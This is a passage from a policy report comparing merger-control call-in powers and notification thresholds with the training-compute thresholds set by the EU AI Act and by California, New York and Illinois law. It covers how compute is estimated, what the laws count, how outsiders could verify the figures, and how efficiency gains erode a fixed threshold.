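The four-week period in the Dutch bill starts when the parties announce the deal, when the authority learns of it, or six months after the agreement takes effect, whichever comes first. The authority must send its first questions within that period. A company that wants certainty can therefore disclose the deal and wait four weeks, while one that keeps quiet may have to wait about seven months. This design seems sensible because it rewards companies for giving the regulator information it lacks.

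Without a firm time limit, a competitor can keep pressing for a review after a deal closes. Vanderlande bought most of Siemens Logistics, a maker of airport baggage systems, in May 2025. A German rival lobbied for a review, and in April 2026 Portugal asked the Commission to take the case. Weil reports that the Commission refused because the parties had completed the deal more than a year earlier, but the Portuguese and Spanish reviews continued.

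Merging banks in the US get certainty much earlier. When the Federal Reserve approves a merger, it must immediately notify the Attorney General (Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020)). The government then generally has 30 days to sue, after which it can no longer challenge the merger on most antitrust grounds.

A safe harbour should depend on honest disclosure. According to The National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), the Commission accused a private equity firm in October 2026 of supplying incorrect or misleading information during the review of a €19 billion deal, and could revoke the clearance.

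The European Competition Network recommends limiting call-ins to deals that appear likely to cause material harm in the country concerned. Countries can also require a minimum turnover or a local connection. Germany has tried a different method for companies that buy many small rivals. In November 2025, its competition authority ordered Remondis, a waste company, to notify it of all future mergers in waste management, whatever their size.

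Regimes also differ in how much the regulator must prove. The Dutch authority could call in a deal if it concluded that the deal may significantly reduce competition, and would then examine it under the normal rules. The FTC had to prove Meta's monopoly in court before it could seek any remedy. A low standard for opening a case and a higher one for reversing a deal would be a reasonable compromise, since an investigation costs a firm far less than a forced sale.

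Interim orders keep two businesses separate while the regulator investigates. The Commission imposed one on Illumina in 2021, so Grail was still an intact company when Illumina spun it off. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority also uses them, because notification of ordinary mergers is voluntary there and companies often complete deals before the authority reviews them. The Dutch bill is weaker because its ban on going ahead with a deal starts only with the call-in decision and does not apply to deals completed before then, although the parties may still have to undo those deals.

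None of these regimes routinely compensates the buyer. The UK Act allows the government to give financial help after a final order but does not require it. A buyer that expects to bear the whole loss has a reason to notify early, but Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model suggests it may also abandon some good deals. If the government had to pay, it would probably be too reluctant to order a sale.

Courts can protect firms from misuse of these powers, but often slowly. In 2022 the UK government ordered LetterOne, an investment company, to sell a broadband provider it had bought the year before. LetterOne had sold the business by the time it lost its High Court challenge in 2024. In security cases, judges are also usually reluctant to replace the government's assessment of the risk with their own.

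### Does a power to unwind justify a higher threshold?

If a regulator can correct its mistakes later, it can afford to exempt more cases at the start. The cost test from the beginning of the report makes this argument more precise. Prior review prevents *p* × *H* × *r* of harm on average. Suppose that a later reversal would prevent a share *u* of the harm from any bad case that went ahead. Review then adds only the part that reversal would have missed, so the threshold becomes

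*H* = *c* / (*p* × *r* × (1 − *u*))

The share *u* is the chance that the regulator finds the case and acts, multiplied by the share of the harm it then prevents, net of the cost of the reversal. If the regulator finds half of the bad cases and prevents 80% of the harm in those, *u* is 0.4, and the threshold in the earlier invented example rises from $40 million to about $67 million.

Several governments have accepted this trade or something close to it. The Dutch bill would require companies to notify a merger only if at least two of them each have national turnover of €75 million, up from €30 million. The government expects notifications to fall from 130 a year to 40, which would free staff to work on call-ins. The bill still needs Senate approval. Gray described call-in powers as "pro-business" for the same reason, and said that Ireland's higher thresholds, due to start in July 2026, would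 remove about half of its roughly 100 annual filings.

France raised its thresholds in September 2026 without adding a call-in power, even though its competition authority has asked for one. An estimated 20% to 30% of previously notifiable deals no longer need a filing, according to The Legal 500's *EU And UK Merger Control Trends Point To Greater Flexibility, Continued Scrutiny* (2026). For deals below the thresholds, France now depends on the Towercast approach, which has so far produced small or very late penalties. The Dutch and Irish figures so far show only that higher thresholds reduce paperwork.

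The main objection is that reversal soon becomes impractical. Once two companies have combined their software, moved their customers and lost some of the staff who ran the old business, a court order cannot easily recreate the separate companies. If the regulator in the example acts only after integration and prevents 20% of the harm instead of 80%, *u* falls to 0.1 and the threshold to about $44 million, barely higher than with no power to unwind. How quickly this happens depends on the business. A dialysis clinic is still a separate building with its own patients years after a merger, whereas Musical.ly was absorbed into TikTok within a year.

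The regulator also has to find the bad cases. Raising the threshold makes this harder because fewer companies report their deals, and Wollmann's work on undisclosed prices suggests that many small mergers attract little notice. If the regulator in the example acted in time but found only 20% of the bad cases, the threshold would be about $48 million. Requiring companies to file a short notice for deals below the threshold would help. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms to inform the Commission of their planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and the Commission passes the information on to national authorities.

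A call-in power also creates costly uncertainty for firms whose deals are harmless. CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms* warns that investors must now assess whether an authority might object to a deal, as well as whether the notification rules apply to it. That assessment adds legal fees. In the example, if it costs $5,000 for each exempt case, exemption saves $15,000 instead of $20,000. With a *u* of 0.1, the threshold falls to about $33 million, which is lower than it would be without the call-in power.

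The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation, doubted that the benefits justified a general call-in power. It noted that the bill's supporters had identified problems in only three sectors, namely vets, daycare centres and family doctors. Parliament responded by excluding deals in which neither party has €50 million of Dutch turnover, and the power cannot take effect until the authority publishes guidelines and offers informal opinions on individual deals. These measures should keep the cost down for small businesses, but they do less for a large company buying a start-up, the kind of deal the power is meant to catch.

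A regulator could make reversal much easier by requiring companies to keep their businesses separate after an exempt deal until the call-in period ends. But that would delay the benefits of every harmless deal, and avoiding such delays is one of the main reasons for having an exemption. Interim orders in selected cases would be less burdensome, but they work only if the regulator learns of the deal before the companies finish combining.

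## Training compute as the measure of size: what the laws count and how well it can be checked

Banking and chemical rules use quantities that outsiders can at least partly check. Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute, which is harder for outsiders to check. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each set a compute threshold in law. A developer above a threshold takes on extra duties but can train and release its model without waiting for approval.

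### Compute lines in the EU and three American states

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

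Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it. Unlike a merger filing, the notice does not start a waiting period.

A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores, and the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

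The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. After designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. Designation resembles the call-in powers in merger law, except that it imposes duties rather than opening an investigation that could undo a deal.

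Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now also restrict access to a model.

The American states set their line ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 covers developers from the start of training if they intend to use that much compute, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's law originally applied only to models that also cost more than $100 million in compute, but an amendment in March 2026 removed the cost requirement, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois enacted a law with the same threshold in July,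 according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states reserve their heavier duties for developers with large revenues.

| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | In force | Publish a report by the time of release; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework |
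| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish and follow safety protocols |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ operations | Starts 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold. It required developers to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, his administration's order on frontier models set up a voluntary scheme with no compute figure and left the choice to the director of the National Security Agency. The firm also reports that only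 a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ when Illinois acted, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers can estimate compute from the model or from the chips. The first method uses the rule of thumb from the beginning of the report:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from the way training works. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and this takes about four more.

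The second method multiplies the number of chips *N*, the time *L* in seconds, the peak speed of each chip *H* in FLOP/s, and the utilisation *U*, which is the share of that peak speed the training run achieves:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first method gives

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

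The developer uses 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 33 days, or about 2.85 million seconds. The Commission's guidelines give the peak speed of an H100 as 989 trillion FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the second method gives

8,000 × (2.85 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Both estimates are 10% below the EU's threshold. Their agreement doesn't necessarily confirm them, because developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the first estimate by what the chips could have done at full speed. The second estimate is independent only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with counters on the chips.

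Either method can give a wrong figure. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the full number in the first formula could overstate the compute several times over. In the second, the peak speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts an operation the same at either precision. A developer that trained in 8-bit arithmetic but entered the 16-bit speed, with the same utilisation, would report about half the true figure.

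### What counts towards the EU total

Under its guidelines, the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| The main training run (pre-training) and later fine-tuning | Yes |
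| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate model to score the new model's answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
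| Failed experiments that leave only lessons for the staff | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that another model produced. In the example, suppose that 200 billion of the 15 trillion tokens are synthetic, and the developer chose them from 2 trillion tokens generated by an earlier model of the same size. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the full 2 trillion took 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer must count all of it, although it discarded nine-tenths of the text. It could not have selected the best tenth without generating the rest.

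Suppose the developer also spends 9 × 10²³ FLOP on further training after the main run. The total is then (9.0 + 0.4 + 0.9) × 10²⁴ = 10.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 3% above the line. If the developer counted only the main run, it would wrongly conclude that it was below the line.

The guidelines also allow any estimate that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 9.0 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.17 × 10²⁵. In the merger study by Kepler and colleagues, a typical adjustment to get below the filing threshold was 3% of the threshold. The 30% margin is about ten times as large, and a developer can use it by picking the lower of two defensible assumptions, without renegotiating with a seller.

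### When one company modifies another's model

Any further training by a developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. A different company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

This exempts nearly all fine-tuning, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* points out. The threshold is a proportion because adding a given amount of data to a larger model takes more compute. A fixed number would therefore treat the same change differently depending on the model's size.

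If the original developer has kept its compute secret and the second company cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a company that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before taking on the duties, ten times as much as a company that had no way of knowing.

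The one-third test also seems to leave a gap just below the main threshold. If a second company took the 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the example and added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so under the test neither company would have to notify the Commission. The original developer would have had to notify it if it had done the same work itself. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant.

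California's law instead counts the compute for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's very large model therefore seems to be outside the law.

### Where the count is ambiguous

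The largest gap in the EU's count is distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. This usually takes much less compute than reaching the same ability from scratch. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model with a trillion parameters, then uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to have it write a trillion tokens of training data. The developer then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including these, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's total is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold, because the EU does not count the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the larger model.

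New York's original act covered models distilled from a frontier model, as A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, but the March 2026 amendment removed that clause too. There was reason to be cautious about covering distilled models, because counting the teacher's compute in full would put a tiny phone model in the same class as the largest models. Still, the EU can designate a distilled model that turns out to be unusually capable.

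Developers sometimes average the parameters of several models to make a new one, and the Commission counts the compute used to train all of them. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each are below the 10²⁵ threshold, but a merger of the two would total 1.2 × 10²⁵. If both are variants of the same earlier model, it is less clear how to count the training they share. Counting it twice would make little sense, but the guidelines have no explicit rule against it.

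Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. Much of the compute can go into producing attempts. Under the Commission's general rule, this compute should probably count even when the attempts fail, just as compute used to generate discarded synthetic data does. The guidelines exclude the compute for training a scoring model, but it is unclear from them whether the compute for running that model thousands of times counts.

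Abandoned runs raise a similar difficulty. A developer that trains for two weeks, finds a fault and starts again from nothing can probably leave out the two weeks, since it keeps only what it learned about the fault. If it restarts from a copy saved after the first week, that week counts because the new model contains its results. It is uncertain whether the second week counts, because it changed the parameters but the developer discarded those changes.

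The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main run begins, since they have to reserve the chips anyway. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep monitoring the total. In the example, training on another 2 trillion tokens would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and take the main run alone to 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The two weeks for notification start when the developer learns that this will happen, and that date may be disputed if managers discussed the extension for some time. California's law has the same weakness, because its test for an unfinished model depends on how much compute the developer "intends to use".

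Later updates can also bring an older model above the threshold. The guidelines tell developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life. If the 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP model received an update of 4 × 10²³ FLOP every three months, the third update would bring its total above 10²⁵ FLOP. But the explanatory text of the Act describes the total as covering work done "prior to deployment", so a developer could argue that updates after release don't count.

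The state laws leave more to the developer. California's definition has no rules on synthetic data, merged models or permitted error, and New York's follows it closely, according to Davis Polk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, found no agreed way to measure training compute and noted that most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, which is less than either the EU or California requires. Two careful developers could therefore easily report different totals for the same model.

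### How outsiders could check the figure

Training compute is harder to audit than a bank's loans. An auditor can ask borrowers to confirm loans that still exist, but a training run is over by the time anyone asks about it. An inspector with access to the finished model can count its parameters but cannot tell from it how many tokens the developer trained it on, or how much synthetic data the developer discarded.

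Regulators therefore depend on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical system for checking reported compute or a way to establish whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs.

The study rates the 20 main possible methods for monitoring compute by how close they are to use. The ratings are based on published research, not new tests.

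| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing and usage records from cloud companies | Usable now | Each company sees only its own customers, and developers may own their chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of compute | Near-term | A customer can spread its work over several companies or countries |
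| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Counters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype designed for this purpose |

Cloud records are the most useful of these today. In the example, the bill would show about 6.3 million chip-hours. Those chips could have performed at most 2.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so the cloud company could confirm that the run did not exceed that figure. It could not tell from the bill whether the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, because the bill does not show utilisation. The run would have passed 10²⁵ at a utilisation of just over 44%, and the developer claims 40%. Records like these would make it easy to detect a developer that reported a tenth of its true compute, but they are not precise enough to decide a case this close to the threshold.

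Ansari cites tests in which recognition software, under favourable conditions, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The software is less accurate when a developer spreads a run over several cloud companies, which is also the simplest way to make the run look small in each company's records.

Chip counters could measure compute more precisely, and researchers have proposed three designs. The first spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which reduces an allowance as the chip works. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The second puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the chip. The third and cheapest would adapt counters that H100s already have, but engineers built those for finding faults and software can access them, so a determined developer might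 be able to tamper with them.

Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four. On that schedule, a programme that began now would reach wide deployment between about 2032 and 2034. The study argues that chips should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment is, because no chip can resist every attack. It also warns that hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and that this period may end before the counters are ready.

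Even a perfect counter would not measure exactly what the law counts. To save memory, many developers discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. If they do this throughout a run, the chips perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The counters in the example would then show 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that counts as 9.0 × 10²⁴ under the EU guidelines. Inspectors would also need the developer's logs, because a counter doesn't show whether a calculation was part of training, a safety test or an ordinary answer to a customer.

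Illinois has come closest to requiring the equivalent of a financial audit. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent expert each year to assess whether they substantially comply with the law and whether their internal controls work, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must not have a financial conflict of interest. The audits should improve record-keeping at the largest companies, but they apply only to developers that already accept they are covered, so a developer that wrongly reported 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no auditor to correct the figure.

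Employees may be a better check on that kind of error, because many people at a company know roughly how large its training runs are. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that Illinois has strengthened protection for internal whistleblowers. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

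The EU has stronger powers to ask for information than the states do, but few people to use them. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit of that size could examine a few disputed estimates closely, but it could hardly audit every developer's logs.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but think it is the best one for deciding which models to examine. They rely on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as training compute increases. Models that make fewer errors are usually more capable, so they can do more harm if misused, and more people may come to depend on them.

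Their stronger argument is that compute can be estimated before training begins, while a regulator can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test, and can count its users only after release. The estimate is also cheap, and because compute costs money, a compute threshold exempts small developers without much paperwork. This fits Bradford's advice to accept a proxy only if it tracks the harm, with the qualification that a better measure is of little use if it arrives too late.

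Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to require notifications, tests and risk assessments. The results of those tests, rather than the compute figure, should then generally determine what safeguards a model needs. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The EU's AI Act largely follows this approach. A developer can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is dangerous, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

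They also think exact measurement matters little at this stage. When they wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals roughly ten weeks of growth, so even with a rough estimate, a leading model would rarely go unnoticed for long.

Heim and Koessler's claim that a compute threshold is hard to evade is the weaker part of their case. They reason that a developer that cuts its compute to get below the threshold ends up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. This holds if the developer keeps using the same training method, but not if it uses distillation, where much of the compute goes into another model. Training methods also improve, so a given amount of compute produces a more capable model over time, though Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress, not evasion.

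Unlike the EU and California, which also count later training, they recommend counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. They cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, but adding 1% to the count would not capture that gain, so their advice was reasonable for the models of 2024. Developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, and a rule that ignored it could now miss a substantial share of the compute. The EU and California are probably right to include later training, even though it makes the count messier.

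Compute is less closely linked to particular abilities than to prediction errors. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions could hardly do arithmetic, but the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, a regulator cannot assume that a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only slightly less dangerous than one trained with 10²⁵.

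These faults seem tolerable for a duty to notify and test. A rule that required approval before training would depend more heavily on the compute estimate, though it would probably still have to use compute, since there would be no model to test. Crossing the threshold could delay a developer by months, giving it a much stronger reason to choose whichever assumptions kept its estimate below. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring a brief notification at, say, half the approval threshold. It would then know about borderline runs in advance and could ask for chip records during those runs.

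## Keeping a compute threshold current as training methods improve

A compute threshold stays at the number in the statute while the models on either side of it change. Developers find better algorithms and prepare better data, so each year they need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* a year and a capability takes *T*₀ FLOP now, then after *t* years it takes

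*T*₀ / *g*ᵗ

With *g* = 3, a developer could two years later match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the American states' threshold, using a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The new model would be well below the states' threshold but still above the EU's, which is 10²⁵ FLOP. About five weeks after that, the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold too.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

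Estimates of *g* vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined scores from 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so the differences between them show what extra compute achieves. If capability rises by *k* for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and by Δ*b* a year with compute held constant, then

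*g* = exp(Δ*b* / *k*)

The averages were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, which gives a *g* of 5.9. Because *k* is inside the exponential, small errors in it change *g* a lot. One Llama generation gives a *g* of about 4 and another about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from a research institute that tracks AI trends, found published estimates from 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the newest estimate, about 2.5 with a range of 1.5 to 7.5, but it mainly measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train one.

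| *g* | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ FLOP | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1 year |
| 60 | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

The higher figures may be more relevant to a legal threshold than they look. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run. But under the EU's count, distillation lowers the legal total even without a new invention. DistilBERT, an early example mentioned in Epoch AI's survey, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

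The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounts for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few old ideas, and the drift could slow if training runs stop growing. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for modern models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude.

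A *g* between 3 and 10 seems reasonable for planning, but the range is too wide for automatic adjustment, because after two years the thresholds calculated from 3 and from 10 would differ by a factor of 11.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI has published a list, running to mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 22 that might have. Only two of its numerical estimates exceed 10²⁶ FLOP: 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3 and a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Grok 4, which came later, is the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings for 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

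Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for 2027 were about 10 and 80 models. Crowell & Moring still counted only a handful when Illinois passed its law in July 2026, so the central forecast looks too high, at least for models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

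One reason is that developers found ways to improve their models with less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend of earlier releases, but used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting post-training. One reply points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

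The lower threshold, the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP, is much easier to cross. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above it by the end of 2028, which looks plausible given how easily the largest companies can now do such runs. In December 2025, the largest data centre could do more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4 (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that data centre could reach the EU's threshold in less than a day.

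### Lower the line or raise it?

A regulator that wants the threshold to keep marking the same capability has to lower it by a factor of *g* each year. To keep the number of regulated developers roughly constant, the regulator has to raise it about as fast as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow by a factor of *h* a year, the two thresholds diverge by a factor of (*g* × *h*)ᵗ over *t* years.

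Epoch AI estimates that *h* has been about 5 since 2020. President Biden's executive order set the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, so an index adopted then would have been in effect for three years.

| Rule since October 2023 | Line in October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Constant capability, *g* = 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Constant capability, *g* = 10 | 10²³ FLOP |
| Growth with the largest runs, *h* = 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

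The rising threshold would now be 25 times the compute used in the largest known training run, so it would cover no publicly known model. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would cover hundreds. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed that level by May 2025, and its count is incomplete for smaller models.

Each index serves a different purpose, so better estimates of *g* and *h* would not settle which to use. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, that ability remains dangerous after larger models appear, and a falling threshold continues to cover it as smaller developers become able to train such models. Unfamiliar dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, which a small regulator can examine closely only if the threshold rises. Defences can also make an ability less dangerous over time. Once software companies have fixed the flaws that a 2026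 model can find, another model with the same skill may be less of a threat.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in November that a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP was too low. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers. The burden is a fair concern, but better training methods could close a hundredfold gap in compute fairly quickly. At *g* = 3, developers could match a 10²⁷ model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about four years, and at *g* = 10 after two.

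Merger law avoids some of this difficulty by tying its threshold to gross national product, which government statisticians publish. No official statistic exists for *g*, and developers keep much of the evidence secret.

A law could set two thresholds, requiring a short notice above a low or falling one and expensive tests above a higher one. This would give the regulator some information about cheap but capable models without burdening every developer equally. The lower threshold would still need a floor, or it would eventually cover university projects.

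### Extra computation at the time of use

A threshold based only on training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions after training. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning often produces better answers. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to produce a 1,000-token answer. If it first reasons for 100,000 tokens, it uses about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed. Its training compute is the same in both cases. The user may choose how long the model reasons, months after the developer estimated its training compute for the regulator.

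This weakens the link between training compute and capability that the threshold relies on. When a developer does not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the model's test scores, but it does not use that method for reasoning models.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggests that regulators could count the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model. Reinforcement learning already counts in California and largely in the EU, but compute used to run the model is harder to include. A million of the long answers above each day would add up to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year, whether the requests were harmless or dangerous, so a yearly total would mostly measure popularity. A limit per task would track the risk more closely, but it would also go out of date, since *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the algorithmic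 efficiency of running models improves about threefold a year. Regulators would probably do better to keep basing the threshold on training compute and to test the models above it with as much reasoning as a well-funded user could buy.

### Who can change the number

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, it falls by a factor of *g*ᵈ while a regulator takes *d* years to respond. At *g* = 3, it falls by a factor of 1.3 during a three-month delay and by a factor of 9 during a two-year delay.

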